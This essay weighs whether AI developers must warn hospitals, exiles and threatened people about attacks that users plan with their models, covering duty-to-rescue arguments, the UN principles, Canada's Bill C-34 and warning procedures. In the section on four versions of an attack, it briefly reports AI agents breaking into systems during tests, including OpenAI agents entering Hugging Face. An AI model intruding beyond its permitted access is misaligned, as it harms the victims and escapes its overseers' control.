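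The fourth premise is often true of AI misuse, since a hacker may tell nobody except the model what he is doing. *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* discusses whether a person who is the only possible rescuer has a stronger duty than one of several. Even if a sole rescuer does have a stronger duty, the presence of other people doesn't excuse anyone from helping when those others do nothing. Each of the five teenagers at the pond should have called for help, even though the other four could have. A developer has less reason to act if the target already knows of the danger, but the developer may still know something the target doesn't, such as the date of a planned attack.

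### What the user can expect the developer to keep secret

The third premise concerns burdens on other people, and a warning may reduce the user's privacy. Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* outlines the philosopher Sissela Bok's four reasons for keeping confidences. She argued that people should control information about themselves, that they should be able to share secrets because relationships depend on it, that a promise of silence binds the person who makes it, and that professional secrecy is useful to society.

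The first two reasons are weak grounds for secrecy when a man tells a chatbot that he will kill his former wife. His plan concerns her life as well as his, and protecting his trust in the chatbot can't matter more than her life. The third reason depends on what the developer promised. A company that announces it may disclose threats hasn't promised to keep them secret, and a promise to conceal a murder plot wouldn't be morally binding.

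The fourth reason is harder to answer, since a duty to warn may deter people from seeking help. But that risk is a reason to warn rarely and reveal little. Bok observed in *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1983) that a growing number of professions claimed a duty of secrecy, partly to reinforce their status as professions. A developer could have a similar motive. If it cites its users' privacy as its reason for not calling a hacked company, one should ask whether a call that named no user would have harmed those users.

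### The argument from contribution

A developer whose model helped the user isn't a mere bystander, and a second argument starts from that fact.

1. The developer's model helped to create the danger or make it worse.
2. Someone who helps to create a danger must bear greater costs to protect its victims than a bystander must.
3. A warning would help to protect the target.
4. Therefore the developer should warn the target even at a cost that would excuse a bystander.

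Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland developed the idea behind the second premise in a book on global poverty. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) explains it with three cases. If Sue pushes a cart down a hill and it hits Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she doesn't put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If she takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart, she enables harm. Her action contributes to the injury, but no complete causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill.

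Barry and Øverland hold that someone who enables harm must sacrifice more to protect the victim than someone who merely allows it, but less than someone who does it. Their reason is that the victim would have been fine if the enabler hadn't been there. Bill can say this to Sue if she removed the rock that would have protected him, but not if she only stood and watched.

A model that finds a way past a hospital's security seems to do what Sue did with the rock. But Woollard thinks that enabling is a form of allowing, and that removing some barriers counts as doing harm. One of her examples is driving away a man's own car when it is shielding him from a falling boulder. By that reasoning, an attacker who deletes a hospital's backups does harm, because the backups are the hospital's own protection. Neither account was written to settle whether we should attribute a model's actions to its developer,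 but if we do, a developer whose model deletes the backups would be more deeply involved than one whose model explains how ransomware works.

A developer may object that the user could have got the same help from another model. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019) gives a good answer. Suppose ten people separately dump waste in a river and it kills a woman downstream, when the waste from any five would have been enough. Each of the ten owes compensation for contributing to her death, even though none of them made the difference. Otherwise every developer could excuse itself by pointing to its rivals, and the victim would have no claim on any of them. The objection does have some force against the second premise, because if another model would have done just as well, the hospital can't say that it would have been fine without this developer.

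Developers can also say that they didn't know what the user was doing when the model helped. This reduces the blame on Barry's view, which treats supplying the means of harm as especially bad when done knowingly, as when a country sells arms to a regime that terrorises its people. But it doesn't remove the duty to act later. Kleinig imagines a hunter whose bullet ricochets off a rock and stuns another man, who falls face down in a puddle. Even if the shot was an innocent accident, the hunter lets the man drown if he sees him and walks away, and most people would expect more of the hunter than of a passing hiker.

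### When someone else chooses to do the harm

Nobody in the hunter's story wants the man to die, whereas a hacker or would-be murderer decides to hurt someone. One could argue that this decision makes the criminal entirely responsible for the harm, as when a man borrows a neighbour's ladder and uses it for a burglary.

A burglar who uses a neighbour's ladder deserves most of the blame. But blame isn't a fixed quantity, so the neighbour still has duties of her own. If she sees him climbing it towards a woman's bedroom window, she should shout or call for help, as should anyone else who sees him. Because the ladder is hers, she should also put up with more inconvenience than other witnesses, such as spending the evening giving a statement.

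The objection that the hacker chose to attack is stronger against a duty to compensate the hospital than against a duty to warn it. Compensation depends on how to divide responsibility for harm already done. The reason to warn is that the hacker won't prevent the harm and the developer may still be able to. A developer that has trained classifiers to detect such misuse also had reason to expect it.

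### Telephone companies, locksmiths and search engines

Criminals also use telephones, lock picks and search engines, and few people think their suppliers have a duty to warn victims. If the arguments above imply that they do, that might be a reason to reject the arguments.

A telephone company usually doesn't know what its customers say, so the rescue argument doesn't apply to it. But if an engineer repairing a line overheard a plan to kill a named woman that night, we would expect the company to act. A search engine has records of what people look for, but a search for a woman's address seldom reveals what the searcher intends. A user who asks a chatbot to plan an ambush outside her office, and explains why, reveals much more. If a search company's staff read something equally clear, they would owe her the same warning.

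A developer's contribution to a harm is best compared to a locksmith's. A locksmith who sells a set of picks has contributed very little to a later burglary. But if a locksmith opens a flat for a man who says he lives there, then learns that the man lied and that a woman is due home in an hour, the locksmith has put her in danger and should try hard to reach her. A model that gives a general explanation of phishing is like the first locksmith, while one that writes a message to trick a particular hospital's payroll clerk is like the second.

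So these suppliers do owe the same duty when they know as much and have given similar help. They rarely meet both conditions, which is why the duty seems strange when applied to them. The rescue argument applies to people who have already come across a danger, so it doesn't require telephone companies to start listening to calls. A duty to search for dangers would need a separate justification.

### Four versions of one attack

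In the cases that become public, the developer usually both knows about the threat and has contributed to it. To consider knowledge and contribution separately, suppose someone plans to lock a small hospital's files and demand a ransom.

| What happens | Does the developer know? | Did its model contribute? | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help, and staff read the exchange | Yes | No | A warning, if it is easy to give |
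| The model helps, and staff find out before the files are locked | Yes | Yes | A warning, and more effort to make sure it works |
| The model helps, and nobody at the developer notices | No | Yes | Nothing it can do yet, but help once it finds out |
| The developer's own agent breaks in during a test | Yes, once staff notice | Yes, with no outside attacker | An immediate warning, a full account and help with repairs |

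When the model refuses, the user may say he already has a hospital password and will do the rest himself. The developer hasn't contributed to the attack, but it should still call the hospital and tell it which password to cancel. If nobody answers, it should try again and perhaps contact a cybersecurity agency, but it doesn't have to send an engineer.

A duty to rescue is easier to override than a duty not to harm, but breaking it without a good reason can be just as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports the philosopher Warren Quinn's analogy that the police can override your right to keep them out of your home more easily than a neighbour can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. A developer that let a hospital lose its files because a phone call might lead to bad publicity would have no good excuse,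 even if its model had refused to help the attacker.

If the model helped, the developer should keep trying until it reaches someone who can act. It should explain what the model did, hand over the traces the hospital needs to find the intruder, and accept the embarrassment. It would still have to do some of this if it learned of the attack a month late, because the intruder may have left a way back in.

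In the last version, the developer has no user to blame and no user's confidence to betray, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The case for a warning is therefore about as strong as it can be, but the developer also has the most to lose, because it would be admitting its own fault. This is a reason not to leave the decision to the managers responsible for the test.

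### What the UN Guiding Principles add

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) make a similar distinction. John Ruggie, who drafted them, explained that a company may cause harm, contribute to it or be linked to it without contributing, and that "a different responsibility is attached to each situation" (Ruggie, 2016). The principles aren't legally binding, but the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them and they apply to every business.

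A company that causes harm should stop it. A company that contributes to harm should stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its power to change the wrongdoer's behaviour, to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible. In both cases, it should also help to remedy the harm. If the harm is only directly linked to its products through a business relationship, the company should still try to prevent or reduce the harm, but it doesn't have to provide a remedy.

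These rules suit suppliers and large customers better than individual chatbot users. However, *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2020) applies the Principles to how people use technology products, and *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (UN B-Tech Project, 2023) describes the UN human rights office's later work applying them to generative AI.

A developer could read the Principles as allowing it to ban the user and do nothing else. Once it has closed the account, it has little leverage over the user, and the Principles say that companies without leverage should consider ending the relationship. But a ban doesn't protect someone whose password the user has already stolen. Under the Principles, a company whose model contributed to the harm should also help remedy it, which can include preventing further harm, and victims can't ask for a remedy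 if they don't know they have been wronged. This is probably the best argument for warnings based on the Principles, although they contain no specific duty to warn victims.

The Principles are less useful when the model refused, because the harm then has hardly any link to the product. They count omissions among a company's activities, so the developer's silence could be called a contribution. But by that reasoning, any business that heard about a crime and kept quiet would be contributing to it. The rescue argument is a better basis for a duty in such cases. The Principles also protect only people's rights, so they cover a hospital's patients but not a chemical company that loses only its designs.

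### Thousands of cases

Singer's passer-by saves one child, but a developer with a billion users will come across new dangers every day. Under Scanlon's principle, the rescues someone has already made count, so that small sacrifices don't add up to an unlimited one. A developer might say it has done its share after the first few hundred warnings.

A large company could probably afford the total cost. If it had 10,000 serious cases a year and spent three hours on each, it would need about 15 full-time staff. These figures are invented, but the cost would have to be many times higher to be a serious sacrifice for a company the size of OpenAI or Google. Unlike someone walking past a pond, a developer can also predict roughly how many cases it will have and hire people in advance. A start-up with ten employees could reasonably do less, and the Principles allow for a company's size.

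Developers also benefit from other people's warnings, such as OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about a repeat offender in Kenya. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a duty of fairness among sailors, who must take their turn at rescuing one another because the practice makes them all safer. A company that accepts tips from rivals and security researchers should do its share of warning too.

Sometimes a developer still won't be able to warn everyone. Feinberg thought that if several people are drowning, each has a right to have the rescuer save as many as possible. The United Nations says companies should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to repair. A developer should therefore warn a woman in danger of being murdered before it warns a shop that may lose its mailing list.

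### Is it enough to tell the police?

Someone who can't swim does enough by alerting a lifeguard, and Hunt suggests that a call to 911 might satisfy the duty to rescue. Unlike a software company, the police can find a suspect, take his guns and guard his target. The company might also say the wrong thing to a frightened victim.

But alerting a lifeguard is enough only if he can be expected to go into the water. If he stays in his chair, the person who alerted him has to try something else. Likewise, a referral to the police fulfils the developer's duty only while the developer has good reason to think they will protect the target or tell her. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff after the campus police released the man who later killed her. A developer can ask whether the police have spoken to the target and, if they haven't, whether there is a reason to wait. If it gets no answer and the danger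 is close, it should warn her itself as far as the law allows.

This is a larger burden than OpenAI's current policy places on it, but a fairly small one per case. Relying on the police makes less sense with hacking, because a company can cancel a password before the police can act on a report.

### When the state is the danger

A developer can't rely on the police when the police are using its model to track dissidents, as in the Chinese surveillance cases. According to the United Nations, companies should respect human rights whether or not the state does. If local law conflicts with those rights, companies should honour them as far as they can.

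One objection is that private companies shouldn't decide which governments deserve their help. Police forces also have legitimate investigations, and nobody has a duty to warn suspected traffickers that detectives are investigating them. A developer will sometimes find it hard to tell a legitimate investigation from persecution, especially if it has only a few files in a foreign language. But in many cases the purpose is clear, as when a security bureau lists citizens to stop from petitioning. The developer can also base its judgement on international human rights standards, which are a better basis than its own politics.

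The risk to the target is a more serious difficulty. If a message from abroad would expose a dissident to arrest, the rescue argument doesn't require the developer to send it, because its third premise is false. The developer should still look for a safer way to help. When companies can't consult the people at risk, the Principles recommend asking independent experts, including human rights defenders, who may know whether a message could reach someone safely. Sometimes it couldn't, and a duty to warn in every case would then do harm. A duty to take reasonable steps to protect the target would allow the developer to stay silent.

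### Which targets have the strongest claim?

The duty that survives these objections is based on what the developer knows. The developer should make a reasonable effort to get a usable warning to an identifiable target, unless the warning would probably do more harm than good or someone else is reliably giving it. The more the model contributed to the threat, the greater the burden the developer should accept.

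A hospital or company being attacked with the model's help has the strongest claim overall. Both arguments apply, the victim can act at once, and the developer doesn't have to identify the user. A named person whom a user plans to kill has the strongest claim under the rescue argument, even if the model contributed nothing, because she could lose her life. Warning her carries a greater risk of false alarm and a greater loss of privacy, but these affect how the developer should warn her more than whether it should. Activists in exile also have a strong claim, because they can often act on a warning and the government endangering them won't give them one.

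The contribution argument is strongest for some of the people who are hardest to warn. When a model writes the invented lover's messages in a romance scam or makes a sexual image from a woman's photograph, it produces the harmful material itself. The developer may not know either victim's name. It can't owe a personal message to someone it has no way to find, but it should spend more time looking for these victims than for a stranger its model had not helped to harm.

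## What would a workable duty to warn require?

Most rules that politicians have proposed since the Tumbler Ridge shooting concern telling the police, and the leading bill would not make a developer tell the person in danger. A workable duty would have to specify who contacts the target, how soon, and what protects a developer that makes an honest mistake. Even a careful procedure works much better for a hospital under attack than for a woman whose former husband writes about hurting her.

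### Proposals since Tumbler Ridge

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting relationship with a user, which probably includes ChatGPT and Claude. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill doesn't require anyone to warn the person the user wants to hurt, though the government could add further measures by regulation, possibly including a warning.

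The crisis rule might have changed little at Tumbler Ridge, where, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT had often recommended professional help to the attacker. A live counsellor might still have helped more than a recommendation.

The bill would also make chatbot companies file a "digital safety plan" with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would have to set out the criteria, "if any", that a company uses to decide when to tell the police that someone may kill or seriously hurt another person. It would also have to give the number of times the company told the police, the forces it told and the circumstances, which the public version would leave out. A company with no criteria and no reports could apparently comply by saying so.

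Under Canada's Bill C-34, penalties run up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for the worst offences reach C$20 million or 5%. A company that took due care has a defence, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The firm expects the rules to take years to come into force. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by December 5 a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year.

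The Government of British Columbia asked for a national threshold for when AI and social media companies must tell the police about credible threats of violence or self-harm. Its premier, David Eby, wants a threshold that protects the companies too, according to paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site. The federal minister responsible told the province he preferred guidelines, Fraser Valley Today reports. In September the province also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to them, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

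The Canadian government had reasons to hesitate. In 2021 it proposed mandatory reports to the police and proactive monitoring of social media, which drew widespread criticism (Geist, 2026). *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that the police knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only her chats. It argues that companies under a legal duty to report would send the police large numbers of ambiguous cases. According to the radio station 620 CKRM, Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" but thinks a narrow rule could cover serious threats that are not imminent.

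Others object to letting companies set the threshold. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa, complains that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy would start with chatbot design and let a regulator inspect companies' safety procedures. In the United States, *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats.

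American legislators have paid more attention to chatbots' users than to the people those users might harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from using companion chatbots. Neither would require a company to contact someone a user threatens.

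Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants chatbot companies to report suspicious activity as banks do. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. They usually have 30 days to file each one, which is far too long when someone is in danger. The law shields firms from lawsuits over the reports and forbids them to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they filed one. This secrecy rule keeps suspects from learning about a report, but it also covers victims who sent money to a scammer, because they are involved in the transaction too. A similar rule for AI companies should state that they may warn victims.

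| Proposal | Who would tell whom | When | Penalty or protection | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34 | The chatbot sends the user to a crisis service; the company tells the regulator how often it called the police | A user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone | Fines tied to revenue; defence of due care | In committee |
| British Columbia's threshold | Companies tell the police | Credible threats of violence or self-harm | Premier wants it to protect companies | Not in C-34 |
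| Marple's bank-style reports | Companies tell the authorities | Suspicious activity | Banks have a safe harbour | Idea only |
| Lior's narrow duty | Company restricts the user, or tells the authorities or an emergency contact | After people review a flag | Negligence suits | Academic proposal |
| Bachar's tort duty | Anyone who knows of a planned wrong tells the victim | Knowledge of the plan | Suits by victims | Academic proposal |

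Bachar's proposal is the only one in the table that clearly requires a warning to the target, and it isn't specific to AI. The Canadian proposals also cover only physical harm and some kinds of illegal or hateful content. None of them would require a company to report a hacker it finds inside a retailer's network.

### Four designs

A duty could come from court rulings on negligence or from a statute that protects developers who follow set steps. Lawmakers could instead permit warnings without requiring them, or create a clearing house that receives developers' reports and contacts the targets itself.

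| Design | Speed | Errors | Privacy | Incentive to monitor | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability decided by courts | Years before anyone knows the rule | Too many warnings once a victim wins | Lawsuits expose chat logs | Rewards not looking | Victims may have to sue abroad |
| Statute with safe harbour | Can set deadlines in hours | Protects honest mistakes | Can limit what a warning contains | Neutral if it starts from existing flags | Can cover foreign targets, but foreign law may conflict |
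| Permission only | As fast as the developer chooses | Allows judgement, and also silence | Depends on the developer | No penalty for looking | Removes one country's legal barrier |
| Clearing house | Adds a step | Can combine evidence | Creates a central file of suspects | Little effect by itself | Can work through foreign counterparts |

Courts are the slowest option. Nine months after the first Tumbler Ridge suit, nobody knew whether OpenAI had owed any duty. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued in California, and that its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province. A dissident's family, without a government's legal budget, would find this even harder. Courts can, however, award people compensation after a company has ignored a danger. Robert Diab, a law professor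 at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that C-34 would make cases against AI companies easier to argue by setting out their responsibilities. But a bill with no duty to warn would mainly help with claims about what the chatbot told the user.

The least burdensome reform would be an exception to the Stored Communications Act that permits developers to warn people in danger. It would cost nothing and would not require anyone to monitor users. But a developer could still stay silent to avoid embarrassment, as a therapist can in Texas.

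A clearing house is the only design that deals with CIGI's complaint about context. If one office in British Columbia had seen both OpenAI's flag and the police's records of guns and mental health crises, it could have judged the danger better than OpenAI or the police did alone. For this reason, *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* calls for an independent body to assess threats. If an American clearing house were a government agency, the Act's emergency exception would already let developers send it messages about a planned killing, and its staff could call the target.

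The main worry is that a new body could receive too many reports. The American centre for child abuse reports received more than 20 million in 2024, and a body that accepted reports of every ambiguous threat from every developer could soon have a backlog. It would also hold files on many people who had only written something angry. It should therefore accept only cases that a developer's staff have reviewed, and delete those it dismisses.

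A narrow statute with a safe harbour looks best for most cases. Permission to warn would come first, and a public body would contact people threatened with violence. The duty would begin when staff conclude that an identifiable target faces serious harm. A developer would keep its protection if it examined its most serious flags within a day, tried at least two ways of reaching the target, left out what the target didn't need and kept a record. It would lose that protection if managers overruled the reviewers without giving a written reason. The developer should warn a hacked company directly, because going through a clearing house would use up the hours when a warning helps most.

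### From the decision to the record

The reviewer who read the messages should recommend what to do, and a second person should decide. The second person should have no responsibility for sales or publicity and should be reachable at night. The reviewer should estimate the probability that the danger is real, and the decision-maker should weigh it against the harm a false warning could do. A start-up with ten employees could hire an outside firm for this, as small companies do for other emergencies.

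Developers should then first contact whoever can reduce the danger soonest without adding to it. That is usually the victim in a break-in and the police in a threat of violence. When the threat comes from the victim's own government, it may be a helpline in another country, or there may be nobody suitable to contact.

The obvious intermediaries for hacked organisations are national cybersecurity agencies and response teams, such as CISA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Poland's CERT Polska. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, publishes a directory of hundreds of teams. Health-ISAC, an industry group, shares warnings among hospitals. Access Now's helpline serves activists and journalists, Front Line Defenders runs an emergency line for human rights defenders, and TibCERT helps Tibetans with digital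 security. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States and Refuge in Britain advise people in danger from a partner. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline helps people shown in sexual images.

Most of these helplines wait for people to contact them. They aren't set up to call strangers and warn them on a developer's behalf, and some might refuse because doing so could damage the trust they depend on. Developers would have to make agreements with them in advance and probably pay for the extra staff.

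The target needs a way to check that the warning is real. The developer could register each warning with the national cybersecurity agency and give the target a reference number. The target would then look up the agency's telephone number and call to confirm the reference. The developer can find the right person at a company by checking for a security.txt file, a standard file that lists a contact for security reports. A private citizen may never have heard of the agency, so a call from a local police officer or an organisation they already know would work better.

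A useful message covers what is happening, how sure the developer is, what to do in the next hour and who can help. It names the user responsible only if the target can't stay safe otherwise. Security teams mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels showing how widely recipients may share a message. If an intruder might be reading the victim's email, a developer could use the red label, which limits a message to the people who receive it.

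The police may ask a developer to delay a warning. A US securities rule offers a model for handling such requests. Listed companies must disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is serious, but the attorney general can delay this for 30 days by stating in writing that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Any extension needs a new statement. A duty to warn could also require requests in writing and put a time limit on each delay, but the limit should be much shorter, perhaps 72 hours for a computer break-in. If someone's life is in danger, the police should get a delay only while officers are protecting that person.

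The developer should record what it knew and when, the probability it assigned to harm, who decided whether to warn, whom it tried to reach and whether it reached them. If it told nobody, it should record why. C-34 would make social media companies keep content that incites violence for a year after removing it, but has no such rule for chatbots. A year seems reasonable for these records too, provided they are kept separate from the user's other data and few employees can open them.

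### A hospital whose data an intruder is stealing

At two o'clock on a Saturday morning, staff at an American developer see that a user is copying patient files from a hospital in Poland with a radiologist's password. They are nearly certain the intrusion is real because the server is returning real records. They find the hospital's number themselves and ask the switchboard for the person on call for IT. They tell that person which account the intruder used, when the intruder first logged in, and which hidden administrator account the intruder created. CERT Polska has the reference number for the case. If nobody at the hospital answers within an hour, the developer asks CERT Polska to try as well and keeps calling.

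Under this procedure, the developer would clearly have to warn the hospital, and could do so without revealing who the user is. If the alarm were false, a technician would lose part of a night's sleep.

Deciding what to do about the patients is harder. European law requires the hospital to tell them if the theft puts them at high risk, but the hospital might cancel the password and tell no one. The developer could ask the hospital to confirm that it had told the patients and, if no confirmation came, inform Poland's data protection authority. Hospitals might then become less willing to take the developer's calls. It would probably be better to leave it to the hospital to tell the patients, unless the developer learns that someone is blackmailing patients.

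American law could also delay the warning, because a cautious lawyer might want time to check whether the Stored Communications Act allows the disclosure. A statute would have to remove that doubt with a safe harbour.

### An exile whom a foreign state is watching

A user who appears to work for an Iranian security unit asks a model to organise notes on a journalist who left Iran and lives in Berlin. The notes contain her address, her usual café and the name of her sister in Tehran, but no plan to hurt her.

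The developer should warn the journalist. It could do so through Access Now's helpline or Reporters Without Borders, which works with exiled journalists and has an office in Berlin. Someone there could tell her in person which details the file contains, then check her phone. If the notes mentioned a kidnapping, the developer should call the German police at once and could contact the helpline afterwards.

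The journalist's sister in Tehran is in more danger and much harder to help. A message from abroad could bring the police to her door. If the developer told the journalist that her sister's name is in the file, the journalist, who knows both her sister and the risks, could decide whether to warn her. But that would be a terrible decision to have to make, and the journalist may have no safe way to contact her sister either.

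The developer may also have come across a genuine investigation. A list of the target's articles and friends suggests persecution, whereas evidence of a bombing would suggest that the investigation is genuine. Two careful reviewers with only a few translated notes could disagree about which it is, and the procedure can't resolve their disagreement.

### A former partner named in violent messages

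A man in Ohio has been telling a chatbot for three weeks that his former wife deserves to suffer. He has given her full name and workplace and once wrote that he would "make her pay", but he has not mentioned a weapon or date. The reviewers think there is a 10% chance that he will attack her. On the ratios used earlier, that justifies warning her privately but not sending officers to his house.

The response that seems best on the merits is the one that American law makes hardest, because of the Stored Communications Act. When the risk is 10% and no date is known, the Act's emergency exception may not let the developer show his messages even to the police. A caller who asked her "Are you safe from your former husband?" would already be hinting at their contents.

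If the law allowed the call, a trained domestic violence advocate should phone the woman at her workplace, because he might still have access to her own phone. The advocate would ask whether she felt safe before mentioning the messages. If she described earlier assaults, or said he had been waiting outside her office, the estimate might rise to 60% and the police should get involved. If she laughed and said he wrote crime novels, the developer could close the case and record why.

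In England and Wales the police could take on more of this. Under Clare's Law, officers can tell someone about a partner's or former partner's violent past, even if the person at risk hasn't asked. Officers do this in person and leave no papers for the partner to find. The scheme is less useful if the partner has no history of violence, though the police can also warn someone about a current threat to their life.

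The procedure offers no good option if she still lives with him and he reads her messages, or if reviewers suspect that the person writing is the victim of the abuse. An advocate might find a safe way to speak to her. If not, the developer would have to choose between a badly timed police visit and silence, and neither is clearly better.

### What yearly figures could show

Outsiders can't judge any of this without numbers. Under C-34, they would learn how often chatbot companies call the police, which is some of the transparency that Geist has argued for in place of mandatory reports. They would not learn whether anyone warned the target. A fuller yearly report might look like the one below, which uses invented figures.

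| Targets | Identified | Warned by the developer or an intermediary | Left to the police | Nobody told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked organisations | 400 | 360 | 10 | 30 |
| People under surveillance | 90 | 6 | 4 | 80 |
| People threatened with violence | 150 | 15 | 120 | 15 |

The report should explain why 80 of the 90 people under surveillance were not warned, because the remedy depends on the reason. A developer that had found no safe way to reach 70 of them would need better contacts among helplines, while one that had never tried would need a different policy. For each target it did not warn, the developer should give the reason: the target already knew, a warning would have increased the danger, no channel existed, the police asked for a delay or the law forbade it.

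The developer needs to follow up on the 120 people left to the police, and can't count them as warned until officers confirm that they told them. Police forces might not answer, and the developer could report that too. It would also be useful to report the median time from a reviewer's decision to the first successful contact, and the number of warnings that turned out to be false.

Because the table leaves out people a developer hasn't identified, a developer could make its record look better by never trying to work out who a user's "ex" is. It should therefore also publish the number of serious cases in which reviewers believed there was a target but didn't identify them. Small numbers could reveal who was warned. If a developer reported warning one Tibetan in Belgium, Chinese officials might guess who it was, so developers should leave out countries and combine small categories.

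Canada could require most of these figures without another act of Parliament, because C-34 would let the government add items to the digital safety plans by regulation. The plans would cover chatbots, but many hackers use coding tools or direct connections to a model, which may fall outside the bill's definition. The plans might therefore omit figures for hacked organisations, which are the easiest targets to warn.
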